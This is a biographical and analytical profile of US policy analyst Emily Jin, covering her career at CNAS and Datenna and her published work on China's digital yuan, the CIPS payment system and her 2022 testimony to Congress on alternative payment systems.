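# Emily Jin: career and published work on US–China economic and technology competition

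## Education, posts and collaborators

Emily Jin is a US policy analyst who writes about economic and technological competition between the United States and China. Most of her published work is about China's digital currency, the systems for cross-border payments in yuan, and the Chinese government's plan to make the country a technological leader and less dependent on foreign suppliers. She testified to Congress about the payment systems in September 2022, while working at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a national security think tank in Washington. She later joined Datenna, a company that supplies governments with open-source intelligence on China's economy.

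Datenna is Jin's most recent employer on record. Lawfare, a site on law and national security, described her as a senior China analyst at the firm when it published *The Programmable State*, her study of the digital currency with Fanusie, on April 17, 2025. That is the latest dated source found for her employment, and it is more than a year and a half old, so she may well have moved since.

Another Emily Jin, who also works between Chinese and English, translates science fiction and in 2023 was a doctoral candidate in East Asian languages and literature at Yale. Search results easily mix the two, partly because Lizzi Lee interviewed both for The China Project. Lee spoke to the translator in *The questionable 'Chinese-ness' of Chinese sci-fi* (2023) and to the policy analyst in *CIPS vs. CHIPS*, an undated conversation about payment systems.

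### Education and early jobs

Jin earned a bachelor's degree in psychology at Georgetown University and a master's in international economics and China studies at the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies. On her staff page, the think tank CNAS lists behavioral sciences, economics, finance and international relations among her academic interests and describes her as natively fluent in Mandarin Chinese.

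Of these, her Mandarin shows most clearly in her published work. For her written testimony to Congress, *Under the Radar* (2022), Jin drew on a slide deck from a research office of China's central bank. In February 2025 the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank on science and technology policy, published her report *A Policymaker's Guide to China's Technology Security Strategy*. In it, she compares the Chinese and English versions of a trade association's statement and finds the Chinese one much angrier in tone. She also relies on a Communist Party study guide to national security, whose technology section she translated for the Center for Strategic Translation.

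Before CNAS, Jin worked at the Export-Import Bank of the United States (the federal agency that helps finance American exports), the Department of Commerce, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank. CNAS lists these as "prior work experience" without dates or titles, so they could have been anything from internships to staff jobs.

### The years at CNAS

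Jin worked in CNAS's Energy, Economics, and Security Program. CNAS's *Energy, Economics & Security* describes the program's subject as the changing global marketplace and its consequences for US national security and foreign policy. The program's researchers study what a government can achieve with economic tools such as sanctions and trade restrictions, and what happens when a rival uses similar tools or builds defenses against them.

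Public sources place her as follows:

- On January 26, 2021, CNAS released *China's Digital Currency* (2021), which Jin wrote with Yaya Fanusie, and presented it the same day at a public event, *Virtual Report Launch* (2021).
- On March 30, 2021, CNAS posted an interview from The Diplomat, a magazine on Asian affairs. The interviewer, Mercy Kuo (2021), in a piece also titled *China's Digital Currency*, introduced Jin as a research assistant at CNAS.
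- On September 20, 2022, Jin testified before a House subcommittee. In the official record, the House Financial Services Committee's *Under the Radar* (2022), she is still a research assistant.
- In November 2022 Wired (2022) quoted her on the digital currency as a CNAS researcher on China's economy.
- In April 2023 Fanusie, writing in The Foreign Service Journal (2023), called her "my colleague" at CNAS and promised a second report on the currency.
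- On February 18, 2025, ITIF published her technology report and gave her title as senior China analyst at Datenna.

The dates she joined and left CNAS are not public, but she was on the staff by March 2021. Her last title there was research associate, so her promotion from research assistant came after the hearing. Fanusie's phrase "my colleague" is weak evidence that she was still there in 2023, because the sentence refers back to the 2021 report. A commentary that CNAS lists among her recent work is better evidence. It asks whether the Belt and Road, Xi Jinping's overseas infrastructure program, would "last another decade". Xi launched the program in 2013, which suggests that the commentary marked its tenth anniversary and that she was at CNAS in about 2023. She is missing from a staff list that CNAS displayed beside news from the last weeks of the Biden presidency, so she probably left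 between 2023 and the end of 2024.

Jin's CNAS publications do not formally represent the think tank's views. CNAS takes no institutional positions on policy and does not lobby, according to the notice accompanying *Under the Radar* (2022), its web edition of her testimony. Jin also stated on the U.S. House of Representatives' *Truth in Testimony Disclosure Form*, which witnesses file before a hearing, that she was testifying in her individual capacity.

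The form also lists five federal contracts that CNAS had received on related subjects, two from an Air Force office for commercial and economic analysis and three from the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range assessments for the US intelligence community. The intelligence contracts name other researchers, and the Air Force contracts name nobody. CNAS reported no related grants or contracts from foreign governments over the previous 36 months. So her employer did paid work on China for the US military and intelligence community while she was writing about China, though nothing on the form connects that money to her papers.

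### Datenna

Datenna describes its business as open-source intelligence on China's "techno-economic ecosystem". Open-source intelligence is analysis of information that anyone may lawfully obtain. The company collects records, then corrects, translates and links them, partly by hand and partly with algorithms. Clients search the results on its platform.

Datenna's *Economic Security* presents the company's platform as a way to find out whether a Chinese company or university laboratory has ties to the defense industry that its own paperwork doesn't show. Exporters need to know this before selling it "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Datenna offers the same service for investment screening and for "knowledge security". These are the company's descriptions of its own product, but they do show that it earns money when governments police technology transfers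 to China. Readers of Jin's 2025 work on technology should keep that commercial interest in mind, as they would with any private-sector analyst.

Her exact title differs between sources. She is a "senior China analyst" in ITIF's report and Lawfare's author note, both from early 2025, but a "China Analyst" in ITIF's undated profile, *Emily Jin*. The profile lists the February 2025 report and a September 2024 ITIF event, but such lists often update automatically while the biography stays unchanged, so the shorter title may be an older one. The profile doesn't establish where she works now or whether she had joined Datenna by the 2024 event.

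At least two other people made the same move from CNAS to Datenna, and Jin thanks both in the ITIF report. Martijn Rasser, a former CIA officer, directed CNAS's Technology and National Security Program. By April 2023 Rasser was managing director of Datenna, Inc. and ran its US operations, according to the biography in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Martijn Rasser* (2023). Megan Lamberth was an associate fellow in the same program, according to CNAS's *Megan Lamberth*. The Org's *Megan Lamberth*, a third-party career profile, lists Lamberth at CNAS from 2019 to 2023 and then as associate director of strategy and analysis at Datenna.

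Jin came from a different CNAS program, but she very likely knew them. No public account covers how she got the job, so whether either helped recruit her is a guess. Rasser has since moved to the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group concerned with technology competition, where he is senior director for economy, according to ITIF's page *Martijn Rasser*.

### Co-author, director and readers

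Yaya Fanusie is Jin's most important collaborator. They co-wrote both of her long studies of the digital yuan, four years apart. Fanusie came to the subject from research on illicit finance. In The Foreign Service Journal, he recalls watching the failure of the petro, a digital token that Washington quickly sanctioned, and then turning to countries that were taking a different approach, chiefly China. By April 2025 he was director of policy for anti-money laundering and cyber risk at the Crypto Council for Innovation, an industry body, as well as a visiting fellow at Georgetown and an adjunct fellow at CNAS. The industry post has some bearing on how to read their second study, which recommends, among other things, that Washington encourage digital finance at home.

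Emily Kilcrease directs the program in which Jin worked. The two are easy to confuse because they share a first name and employer. According to CNAS's *Emily Kilcrease*, she was a deputy assistant US trade representative, served on the National Security Council staff, and worked for years on the committee that reviews foreign investments in American companies for security risks. She and Jin earned their degrees from the same two universities. They also appeared at a CNAS event on the US "playbook" for sanctioning China with John Hughes, an adjunct senior fellow in the program and a partner at the advisory firm DGA Group.

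In her testimony, Jin thanks eight people for helping to develop its ideas. Four belong to the CNAS program: Kilcrease, Fanusie, and the adjunct senior fellows Alex Zerden (founder of Capital Peak Strategies) and Rachel Ziemba (founder of Ziemba Insights). The others are Elina Ribakova, Matthew Johnson, Martin Chorzempa and Jonathon Sine. In the ITIF report, published after she changed employers, Jin again thanks Johnson and Sine, along with Rasser, Lamberth and Robert Atkinson, who wrote ITIF's September 2024 study of Chinese innovation in advanced industries. These acknowledgments do not imply endorsement, and in both documents Jin takes sole responsibility for any errors.

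ITIF, a nonprofit that describes itself as nonpartisan, published the report, and Jin thanks it for "providing a platform". She wrote the report as a Datenna analyst, and nothing suggests that she was ever on ITIF's staff.

### Terms that recur in her work

The renminbi (RMB) is China's currency, and the yuan is its unit, as the pound is the unit of sterling. The People's Bank of China (PBOC), the country's central bank, issues the renminbi and supervises the main system for settling cross-border payments in it.

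A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is digital money issued by a central bank, whereas the balance in an ordinary bank account is a commercial bank's promise to pay. By early 2021 dozens of central banks were studying CBDCs, and CNAS's January 2021 report put the PBOC in the lead. China's CBDC is the e-CNY, or digital yuan, which appears in Jin's earlier texts as DCEP (Digital Currency/Electronic Payment).

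A stablecoin is also digital money, but a private company issues it and promises to keep its value fixed, usually at one dollar. Stablecoins move between digital wallets whose owners can be anywhere and can easily stay anonymous. As the Council on Foreign Relations explains, this means they can largely bypass capital controls, a state's limits on how much money crosses its borders. China has such controls, and its leaders are apprehensive about dollar stablecoins.

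Sanctions are bans or limits that a government places on dealings with a particular country, firm or person. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies cut the Russian central bank off from reserves held in their currencies. Secondary sanctions are penalties on third parties that do business with a sanctioned person or firm. If a Chinese bank handles payments for a sanctioned Russian company, for example, the United States can threaten to shut the bank out of the dollar system, even if no American took part and the bank broke no Chinese law. The threat works only as long as the bank needs dollars, which is why an analyst of sanctions would take an interest in Chinese payment systems.

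Export controls are government limits on selling certain goods or technology abroad. They can also apply after a sale. In August 2024, the Dutch government decided to require licenses before ASML, a Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, could service some of the equipment it had already installed in China. Sanctions generally target a party, while export controls target a product, but the two overlap in practice. The United States, for example, also keeps a list of foreign firms that exporters need a license to ship controlled goods to.

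## The digital yuan and state surveillance

Jin and Fanusie have written about the e-CNY together three times, in January 2021, September 2021 and April 2025. Their central claim, that the currency matters more as a source of data for the Chinese state than as a rival to the dollar, has barely changed, but their advice to Washington has become much tougher. Evidence from 2026 supports much of what they wrote about the system's design. But ordinary people still make few payments with it, which limits how much the state can learn about them.

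### How the e-CNY works

The system has two tiers, which Fanusie described in 2023 in The Foreign Service Journal. A payment works roughly like this:

1. The PBOC creates the currency and issues it to a group of financial institutions.
2. Those institutions distribute it to the public through digital wallets. A user typically downloads the PBOC's app and picks one institution's wallet inside it.
3. The user pays from a phone, a wearable device or even a car, and a central ledger records the payment.
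4. The transaction data goes straight to the financial authorities. With older payment systems, a private firm holds the data and the government has to get it from the firm.

The PBOC calls its privacy policy "controllable anonymity". The two parties to a payment can stay private from each other, but the central bank sees every transaction. The PBOC says that these records carry no names, and that it looks up identities only when it suspects a crime. It also offers anonymous wallets for small sums. Researchers at University College London questioned how anonymous these wallets are, according to Central Banking's *Digital yuan project should rethink anonymity, paper urges*.

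The Carnegie Endowment (2021) described three data centers behind the network. One matches wallets to real identities, another tracks who owns e-CNY and how they spend it, and a third analyzes payment flows for financial risks and illegal behavior. All three reportedly belong to the PBOC. If so, little more than the bank's own rules prevents it from linking names to payments. Fanusie calls the PBOC's promise "paper-thin" because the Communist Party can decide what counts as a crime.

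Mu Changchun, who ran the PBOC's digital currency institute, defended the policy in remarks reported by China Banking News. He argued that the authorities need some visibility to stop money laundering, terrorist financing and tax evasion, and that no country has considered full anonymity for a CBDC. That is a fair point about CBDCs in general, but the harder problem in China is who checks the central bank. According to a summary of research from Stanford Law School, without extra safeguards people "would just have to assume" that the PBOC was acting legally when it froze someone out.

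Money is "programmable" when someone can attach conditions to it that the payment system enforces automatically, using code called a smart contract. Pilot programs in some Chinese cities issued e-CNY that could be spent only on specific kinds of transport. *China Is Making Smart Money* (Fanusie and Jin, 2021) describes a plan by the steelmaker Baowu to pay its freight carrier in e-CNY. The system would use that money to pay the truck driver and the storage facilities, verifying each payment for tax purposes. Fanusie and Jin acknowledged that the Chinese press reports were vague and that they didn't know whether the tax authorities would receive the data automatically, though they thought it likely.

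### Three studies, 2021 to 2025

Few technical details were public when Fanusie and Jin wrote their first report, the CNAS study. They argued that the PBOC wanted the data that private payment firms held on Chinese consumers. PBOC officials talked about using such data for monetary policy and for catching criminals, while more senior officials stressed its value for enforcing party discipline. Fanusie and Jin concluded that the digital yuan would give the Party more control over private transactions. They also expected it to help punish citizens alongside the social credit system, China's collection of official ratings and blacklists.

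The social credit claim was the weakest part of the argument. Hoffman (2021), who was no defender of the project, told a US commission in April that the PBOC was involved in both the digital yuan and the social credit system, but that a link between them was "not yet clear".

The first report's recommendations were mild. According to a library summary of the CNAS report, the authors wanted Washington to:

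- press China diplomatically for transparency and restraint
- monitor the risks of data collection on Americans
- give CBDCs a higher priority in the national security agencies
- assess American companies' ties to the system.

Fanusie and Jin's September 2021 article describes the digital yuan's pilots. By then, about 21 million people and 4 million businesses had wallets and had made some 71 million payments. More than 100 gas stations in Shanghai accepted the currency, Sichuan province was trying it for housing subsidies, and one bank had produced love-themed wallets for newlyweds. The article gives more weight to economics than the first report did. Xi had called data a "new factor of production" in 2017, and Fanusie and Jin expected the state to pass what it learned to Chinese companies, giving them an edge over foreign competitors.

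They also saw a threat to sanctions. Baowu had built a platform for letters of credit, which are banks' promises to pay an exporter once it meets agreed conditions. If the platform adopted the e-CNY, they wrote, payments might escape the sanctions checks that banks normally make. This was conjecture, since they thought the combination "logical" but cited no plan for it. They advised the United States to treat financial technology as a national security matter, review American investment in projects such as China's state-backed blockchain network, and take the lead on CBDCs at the Bank for International Settlements, a forum for central banks. They also wanted it to propose a framework for CBDCs that protect privacy.

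In the 2025 paper, Fanusie and Jin argue that the two-tier design and programmability together allow closer tracking of transactions. They write that the government promotes the currency by offering incentives and building it into essential services, with the aim of making the economy more "intelligible" and easier to control. The main dangers they list are more surveillance, less privacy and economic retaliation against foreign firms. They recommend that Washington prohibit US entities from using the e-CNY, influence the standards for other countries' CBDCs, and encourage digital finance at home.

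The ban is the biggest change. In January 2021 Jin and Fanusie only wanted to know what ties American companies had to the system, and in 2023 Fanusie, writing alone, wanted Washington to warn companies about the risks. Fear of retaliation probably explains much of the shift. Fanusie pointed out that the PBOC could block a foreign company's wallet "at the proverbial flip of a switch", and cited the clothing chain H&M, which major Chinese shopping sites and ride-hailing services dropped in 2021 after it raised concerns about forced labor in Xinjiang. The case shows that Beijing will punish a foreign company for its opinions, but also that it can do so without a digital currency.

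A US ban would stop American companies from accepting the e-CNY, which would cost them business in China. In her 2022 testimony, Jin predicted that foreign companies would probably have to accept the currency or give up a significant part of the Chinese market, and noted that McDonald's already accepted it. American companies would lose little business while most customers can pay some other way, but a great deal if the e-CNY became the default.

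### Legibility

Jin explained the theory behind these worries in the same testimony. She borrowed the idea of legibility from the political scientist James C. Scott's *Seeing Like a State* (1998). A society is legible when its government can make sense of it through simple measures. Jin argued that a state must be able to read its people's behavior before it can use them as a source of national power. She wrote that China intends to collect as much data on its population as possible through the e-CNY. If it managed to use the data for both economic growth and tighter social control, it would become the "People's Republic of Digital Legibility".

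At the hearing, Jin added that the data might eventually help the state predict behavior, depending on how good the PBOC's analysts become. She contrasted this with respect for financial privacy, which she considers central to American innovation.

The idea of legibility explains why a government would want records of bus fares and grocery bills, which reveal little one at a time. But Jin uses only part of Scott's argument. Much of his book, subtitled *How Certain Schemes to Improve the Human Condition Have Failed*, is about governments that did great damage because they trusted their simplified picture of society. A central bank with complete payment records could misread them too. Jin's "if" allows for that possibility, but she doesn't discuss it.

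She also raised the more hopeful possibility that, if programmability works, Beijing might partly relax its capital controls, and some political and economic liberalization could follow. Presumably a government that can attach conditions to individual payments has less need for blanket limits.

Two months later, Conrad (2022) quoted both authors in the Wired article *China's Digital Yuan Works Just Like Cash*. Jin argued that Chinese policymakers were building both the technology and an "institutional environment" in which people would come to accept a currency with "social control implications". Fanusie said that the PBOC was laying the groundwork for the e-CNY to become China's default payment system in 10 to 15 years, and that its slow early growth therefore proved little.

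### The Alipay objection

Most Chinese consumers already pay by phone, with Alipay or WeChat Pay. Scott Dueweke of the Wilson Center, who testified at the same hearing as Jin, put the two apps' combined volume in 2020 at 294.6 trillion yuan, or about $45.6 trillion. If the state can already access those records, it would learn little more from a government currency.

In their September 2021 article, Fanusie and Jin reply that the government never had easy and complete access to private firms' data, whereas the e-CNY is the government's own system. But they also describe three new data laws that, combined with the state's broad national security powers, could force technology firms to hand over customer data directly. This weakens their argument, because the stronger those laws are, the less the e-CNY adds to the state's access to data.

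The e-CNY would still give the state faster and more complete payment data, along with the power to intervene. Investigators who demand records from Alipay usually learn about a payment after it has gone through, while an operator that runs the payment system can watch payments as they happen and, at least in theory, stop them. The objection is therefore much stronger against the claim about data than against the claim about control. But the e-CNY gives the state new information only if people use it.

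### The record by 2026

Use of the digital yuan has grown enormously since the first pilots, though not in the way the surveillance argument would suggest. The table combines figures from Fanusie and Jin in 2021, Fanusie in 2023, and Xinhua's *China upgrades digital yuan system to expand payment, smart contract services* (2026). The averages are value divided by number of payments.

| Period | Payments | Value | Average payment |
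|---|---|---|---|
| Launch to June 2021 | 71 million | $5.3 billion | about $75 |
| Launch to August 2022 | 360 million | $14 billion | about $39 |
| Launch to September 2026 | 4.3 billion | $4.61 trillion | about $1,070 |
| September 2026 only | 99.67 million | about $278 billion | about $2,790 |

China has about 1.4 billion people, so the September figure works out to one payment that month for every 14 people. The number of payments rose by only 12 percent in a year, while their value rose by 123 percent. Companies and institutions moving large sums probably account for most of the growth in value. Even the total since launch, about 31 trillion yuan, is roughly a tenth of what Alipay and WeChat Pay handled in 2020. So the state can currently learn little from the e-CNY about how its citizens live. Fanusie and Jin's 2021 prediction that programmability would support "smarter business-to-business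 transactions" looks more accurate.

Until the end of 2025, the e-CNY was digital cash, a direct claim on the central bank. On January 1, 2026, it became "digital deposit money", as PBOC deputy governor Lu Lei explained in China Daily's *Advancing from digital cash to digital deposit money* (2026). The e-CNY in a commercial bank's wallet is now that bank's debt to the customer, much like an ordinary deposit, according to China Daily's *China upgrades e-CNY infrastructure for digital deposit era* (2026). Lu said the change addresses banks' fear that digital cash would drain their deposits. Fanusie and Jin's 2021 description of a currency that lets people hold the central bank's money directly is therefore out of date.

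Their argument about surveillance mostly holds after the change. Balances now earn interest in wallets that customers register under their real names, which rewards people for identifying themselves and fits the 2025 paper's point about incentives. The new central platform also manages wallets and provides data services and "intelligent risk controls", so the data remains centralized even though the debt has moved to the banks. In January 2021 they were sure that the currency would not use blockchain, but the upgraded system includes blockchain services.

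China Daily lists prepaid funds, supply chain finance, subsidies, shopping coupons and migrant workers' wages as uses for the smart contracts that make the digital yuan programmable. Trivium China's *China unlocks more use cases of e-CNY smart contracts* (2026) describes a wage pilot in Chengdu. Some of these uses protect ordinary people. Chen, Zhang and colleagues, in *Digital RMB*, expected smart contracts to stop merchants from taking prepayments and disappearing. None of the listed uses punishes anyone or draws on social credit, though state media would be unlikely to publicize such uses. In 2019 the PBOC's Mu warned that smart contracts with functions beyond those of a currency could reduce it to a kind of coupon, Forkast reported.

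Evidence on cross-border use of the e-CNY is mixed. Its cross-border settlement platform signed its first 26 direct participants in June 2026, and experts quoted in China Daily's *Digital yuan use gathering pace* (2026) saw broader and more regular commercial use. The most worrying report is a Wall Street Journal opinion piece, *China's Myanmar Project Could End U.S. Sanctions* (2025). It says that documents its writers reviewed show China helping Myanmar's military junta build a payment system on the e-CNY, beyond Washington's reach. That is close to what Fanusie and Jin feared in 2021, but it is one project in a small economy. In *Will Central Bank Digital Currencies Revolutionize Global Finance?*, Tan (2025) doubts that CBDCs will change international finance as much as some predict. Jin was also cautious in her testimony, saying she didn't expect Chinese payment systems to gain much ground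 until foreigners trusted the renminbi as a store of value.

### Does the United States need a digital currency?

At the 2022 hearing, Representative Michael San Nicolas asked every witness whether the United States needs some form of digital currency, "whether it is a CBDC or a stablecoin", and Jin said yes. Representative Jake Auchincloss later asked whether the country needs a CBDC to outcompete China, and Jin replied, "I don't think it is a necessary condition". She agreed with Auchincloss that the government could research a digital dollar without producing one.

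The answers are consistent, because a privately issued dollar stablecoin would satisfy the first without a CBDC. They also fit the January 2021 report's view that the United States "might not necessarily need" its own CBDC but had to adapt to changes in payments. Her yes went a little further than the report's summary, which doesn't call for any kind of digital dollar. But it was a one-word answer to a yes-or-no question, so it would be a mistake to read much into it.

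US policy has since firmly favored stablecoins over CBDCs. In January 2025 the Trump administration banned federal action to establish, issue or promote CBDCs. That July the GENIUS Act created a framework for regulated American banks to issue dollar stablecoins, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *Why China Is Spooked by Dollar Stablecoins and How It Will Respond*. A four-year ban on a US CBDC in a housing bill was due to become law on July 11, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *US CBDC Ban Set to Become Law at Midnight* (2026).

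All this fits what Jin told Auchincloss, and Fanusie's stated view that private companies would build better digital money than the government. But it rules out their September 2021 proposal that Washington promote CBDCs that protect privacy. It also complicates their 2025 recommendation that the United States shape the standards for other countries' CBDCs, because the executive order forbids promoting CBDCs abroad as well as at home. American officials can still object to China's model, but they can't offer an American CBDC as an alternative.

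## China's payment systems and the 2022 testimony to Congress

On February 26, 2022, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, the European Commission announced that several major Russian banks would lose access to SWIFT, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions. The final list included seven banks but left out Gazprombank so that energy payments could continue. Many observers then asked whether Russia could turn to CIPS, China's system for clearing and settling payments in renminbi. Jin spent much of 2022 arguing that CIPS would not help Russia much for now, but that Washington should monitor it.

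Jin first made the case at length in *Why China's CIPS Matters (and Not for the Reasons You Think)*, an April 2022 article for Lawfare. Staff of the House Financial Services Committee cited the article several times in their background memo for the September 20 hearing on alternative payment systems, where Jin was one of five witnesses. Her written testimony builds on the article and adds two future scenarios and seven recommendations.

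### How SWIFT and CIPS fit together

Jin's central distinction is between SWIFT, which carries messages, and CIPS, which moves money, so calling CIPS "China's SWIFT" is misleading. The closest American counterpart to CIPS is CHIPS, a private system that clears and settles payments in dollars.

SWIFT is by far the older of the two systems. A group of 239 banks from 15 countries founded it in 1973, according to *Sanctions, SWIFT, and China's Cross-Border Interbank Payments System*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Jin incorrectly told Lee that the United States, the European Union and some G7 countries had created it. The EU did not yet exist in 1973. Her Lawfare article correctly calls SWIFT a cooperative of mostly Western banks.

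China began developing CIPS in 2012 and launched it in 2015 to make cross-border renminbi payments cheaper and more efficient. State-owned banks, exchanges and some Western banks own stakes in it.

Suppose that a Brazilian importer owes a supplier in Shanghai one million yuan. The importer uses bank A, and the supplier uses bank B. Bank A is only an "indirect participant" in CIPS, so it needs a direct participant, bank C, to act for it. In simplified form, based on Jin's description, the payment goes like this:

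1. Bank A charges the importer and sends bank C a SWIFT message, asking it to pay bank B.
2. Bank C takes one million yuan from the account that bank A keeps with it and enters the payment in CIPS.
3. CIPS moves the money from bank C to bank B, which Jin calls clearing, and makes the transfer final, which is settlement.
4. Bank B credits the supplier.

SWIFT is involved only in the first step, but the payment can't start without it. In 2022, SWIFT messages accompanied an estimated 80 percent of CIPS payments, according to Benn Steil's *How Cross-Border Chinese RMB Flows May Weaken U.S. Sanctions*, a Council on Foreign Relations article from about 2026. If bank A were a direct participant, it could send its instructions through CIPS without SWIFT.

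In June 2022, CIPS had 76 direct participants, made up of Chinese institutions and the Chinese branches of some foreign banks. Jin thought other foreign banks were absent because giving them direct access would erode the PBOC's control over how people use renminbi abroad.

She also found evidence that the PBOC wanted to rely less on SWIFT. Her testimony reproduces two images from a 2018 presentation by the central bank's payments researchers. One shows that CIPS has its own channels that bypass SWIFT. The other is a map on which dashed lines to the Americas represent payments that use SWIFT, while solid lines run to other regions. Jin took the solid lines to mean that China aimed to settle those payments without SWIFT, though she said it was unclear how. Her reading infers a lot from line styles, but the map is the most original evidence in the testimony, and later developments support her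 interpretation.

### The figures for 2021

Jin reported that CIPS processed about 80 trillion yuan ($12.68 trillion) in 2021, up 75 percent from the year before, against $140 trillion a year for SWIFT. By that measure CIPS was about 9 percent of SWIFT's size.

The ratio is rough. SWIFT doesn't process money, so the $140 trillion must be the value of the payments its messages describe. The same payment can be counted in both totals because most CIPS payments also involve a SWIFT message. The SWIFT figure may also include some payments more than once, since a payment that passes through several banks needs a message at each step.

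The gap is far wider by number of transactions. Committee staff put CIPS at about 13,000 transactions a day, worth $61.3 billion, and SWIFT at more than 42 million. CIPS therefore handled about 0.03 percent as many transactions as SWIFT, with an average payment of about $4.7 million. These figures explain Jin's statement to Lee that CIPS was less than 1 percent of SWIFT by transaction volume.

The CIPS total comes from Jiefang Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Party's Shanghai committee. Jin told Lawfare's readers to take its numbers "with a grain of salt" because the state backs it. A footnote in her testimony mistakenly calls it the newspaper of the People's Liberation Army, probably because the army's paper, Jiefangjun Bao, has a similar name. The error doesn't affect the figures, but it changes what bias a reader should look for. CIPS is based in Shanghai, and the article Jin cited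 is about financial standards that Shanghai introduced, so the paper was praising a local success.

### Why CIPS offered Russia little

CIPS handles only renminbi. In *China's CIPS*, an interview with Kuo (2022), Jin explained that the system would help Russian companies only when they traded directly with China in renminbi, through banks in the CIPS network. In 2020 the renminbi accounted for just 6.3 percent of payments between the two countries. Russia would find it even harder to pay other countries in renminbi, which made up 1.92 percent of global trade finance in 2022, compared with 87.38 percent for the dollar.

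Jin also wrote in her Lawfare article that the renminbi's share of payments over SWIFT had risen from 1.65 percent in 2020 to 3.2 percent in 2022. According to CSIS, the share was back down to 2.1 percent by April 2022, the month she published the article. In her September testimony, she put it at about 2 percent.

At one point in her testimony, Jin overstated how far Russia and China had moved away from the dollar. She said that since 2019 they "have replaced the dollar with their own currencies" in bilateral trade. That is hard to reconcile with the 6.3 percent figure she gave Kuo, or with her statement in April that the two countries still settled most of their trade in euros.

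Her view of CIPS and Russia changed little over the following year. At a Peterson Institute event in November 2022, she said there was no "smoking gun evidence" that Russian institutions had used CIPS to evade US sanctions in a meaningful way, but that this was "the fear right down the line" (South China Morning Post, 2022). *The Renminbi's New Role* (McGregor, 2023) quoted her in April 2023 as saying that CIPS was "still far, far away" from having significant influence. But she thought it fair to assume that senior Chinese policymakers had US sanctions in mind as they improved it.

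### Two cases for the future

In Jin's "base case", the dollar remains the world's reserve currency and the Chinese and Russian systems can't seriously challenge it. Central banks held 59 percent of their reserves in dollars in 2022 and only about 2 percent in renminbi. The dollar had recovered from the launch of the euro within a few years, and the global financial crisis had made it more of a safe haven. China itself kept 50 to 60 percent of its reserves in dollars.

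China also had reasons not to break away. It needed SWIFT to connect CIPS to the world, and Jin quotes a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences who wanted China to become "too connected to fail". In April she had called this a paradox, because Beijing wants CIPS to be both part of the existing system and a viable alternative to it.

Jin thought the base case still carried a risk for Washington because enough alternative systems might combine to provide "escape valves" for sanctioned governments, even if the amounts were too small to defeat sanctions altogether.

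In her "alternative case", China makes painful reforms and lifts its capital controls, and foreigners become more willing to hold renminbi. By then China has had years to perfect CIPS, and foreign banks join it to avoid missing out on the Chinese market. China might eventually be able to challenge American financial leadership.

In the April article, these reforms would come about as the world split into more distinct blocs, authoritarian countries got used to working together, and competition pushed China to change. Jin thought this might not happen until long after 2030, and that China was "highly unlikely" to reform in the foreseeable future because its leaders cared more about social control and financial stability. The testimony leaves out the blocs and the date, which makes the alternative case seem more imminent than she had suggested five months earlier. The escape valves in the base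 case are a better reason to act soon, since they don't depend on reforms that China's leaders most want to avoid.

### The seven recommendations

Jin wanted the US government to:

- monitor the growth of alternative payment systems and their links to each other, including arrangements between China, Russia and Iran
- publish an annual report on the dollar's role in global payments, covering CIPS, its Russian counterpart SPFS, and the world's currency swaps (agreements between central banks to exchange currencies)
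- make cross-border dollar payments cheaper and more efficient
- prepare economic measures to restrict alternative systems, including secondary sanctions
- build up expertise, with teams of analysts at the Treasury and the Federal Reserve and support for outside researchers
- write a long-term strategy for the dollar and update it every two to four years
- take an active part in setting international standards for digital assets and payment systems, whether or not it issues a digital dollar.

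Four of the seven recommendations are about gathering information or planning, and only one would restrict anyone. This fits the approach Jin recommended at the hearing, "informed, anticipatory, but not overly alarmist". Her proposal to support outside researchers may be sound, but she had an interest in it because it would also benefit think tanks such as her employer.

Jin also asked whether the United States has the political and economic means to keep absorbing the world's savings, a burden that comes with issuing the main reserve currency. If not, she asked, is it willing to accept a larger role for other currencies? She left both questions open, though the strategy document would presumably need to include answers.

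Jin put several conditions on the sanctions proposal: the government should decide in advance what would trigger a response, the trigger should be the use of CIPS to help sanctioned parties, and the Treasury should study the likely side effects before acting. The proposal was much narrower than a bill that Senator Marco Rubio and two colleagues had introduced in March 2022, which would have frozen or closed the US accounts of Chinese financial institutions that used CIPS or SPFS to deal with a Russian institution.

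Jin was less clear about how much evidence she would require. In her written testimony, she would allow secondary sanctions where there is "reasonable doubt" that evasion is under way, presumably meaning reasonable suspicion. But when she spoke to the subcommittee that day, she required "proof", and in her interview with Lee she said "clear evidence". Cutting a large Chinese bank off from the dollar on suspicion alone could do a lot of damage to the world economy, so the stricter standard is the safer one to attribute to her.

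The two versions also differ on who could be punished. The written version covers institutions that connect directly to CIPS, which would have excluded most foreign banks in 2022, while the spoken version covers any financial institution that facilitated the payments.

### The other witnesses

At the hearing, Jin answered questions only about digital currency, including the digital yuan and whether the United States needs an equivalent. Nobody asked her about CIPS. Chairwoman Maxine Waters later sent her written questions, and the printed record includes her replies.

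The hearing was about "alternative payment systems," a term committee staff used for everything from interbank networks to phone apps. Each witness concentrated on a different part of the subject.

Scott Dueweke of the Wilson Center was the most alarmed. He described a global ecosystem of payment apps, cryptocurrencies and stored-value cards, connected by hundreds of exchanges, that let money move without going through a bank. He warned that if China combined its payment apps with the digital yuan, Congress might soon be unable to regulate the result. Jin expected any serious threat to take much longer to develop. Dueweke also said that new Chinese and Russian systems bypass SWIFT, but Jin based her whole account of CIPS on its dependence on SWIFT, and most CIPS payments in 2022 did depend on it.

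Carla Norrlöf of the Atlantic Council held the view of the dollar closest to Jin's. She told the subcommittee that China was "nowhere near the United States" and that the dollar would probably stay dominant even in the long term, though its lead had narrowed since 2017. She thought sanctions were probably one reason countries were looking for alternatives, and advised Washington to avoid penalties that others would see as unfair or too harsh.

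A serious objection to Jin's sanctions proposal is that if the United States punishes banks for what they do through CIPS, other banks may decide they need a system Washington can't reach. Her own testimony supports this objection, since she wrote that the sanctions on Russia gave China a strategic incentive to strengthen its payment systems. Her call to study the side effects first allows for this concern, but she never weighs it directly.

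Jonathan Levin of Chainalysis and Ari Redbord of TRM Labs thought private American innovation was the best answer to China. Redbord said that 99 percent of the value of stablecoins backed by government-issued currencies was tied to the dollar, and argued that regulated dollar stablecoins would protect the dollar's dominance and the power of US sanctions. Both men worked for companies that trace cryptocurrency payments for governments and businesses, so they stood to gain from wider use of stablecoins.

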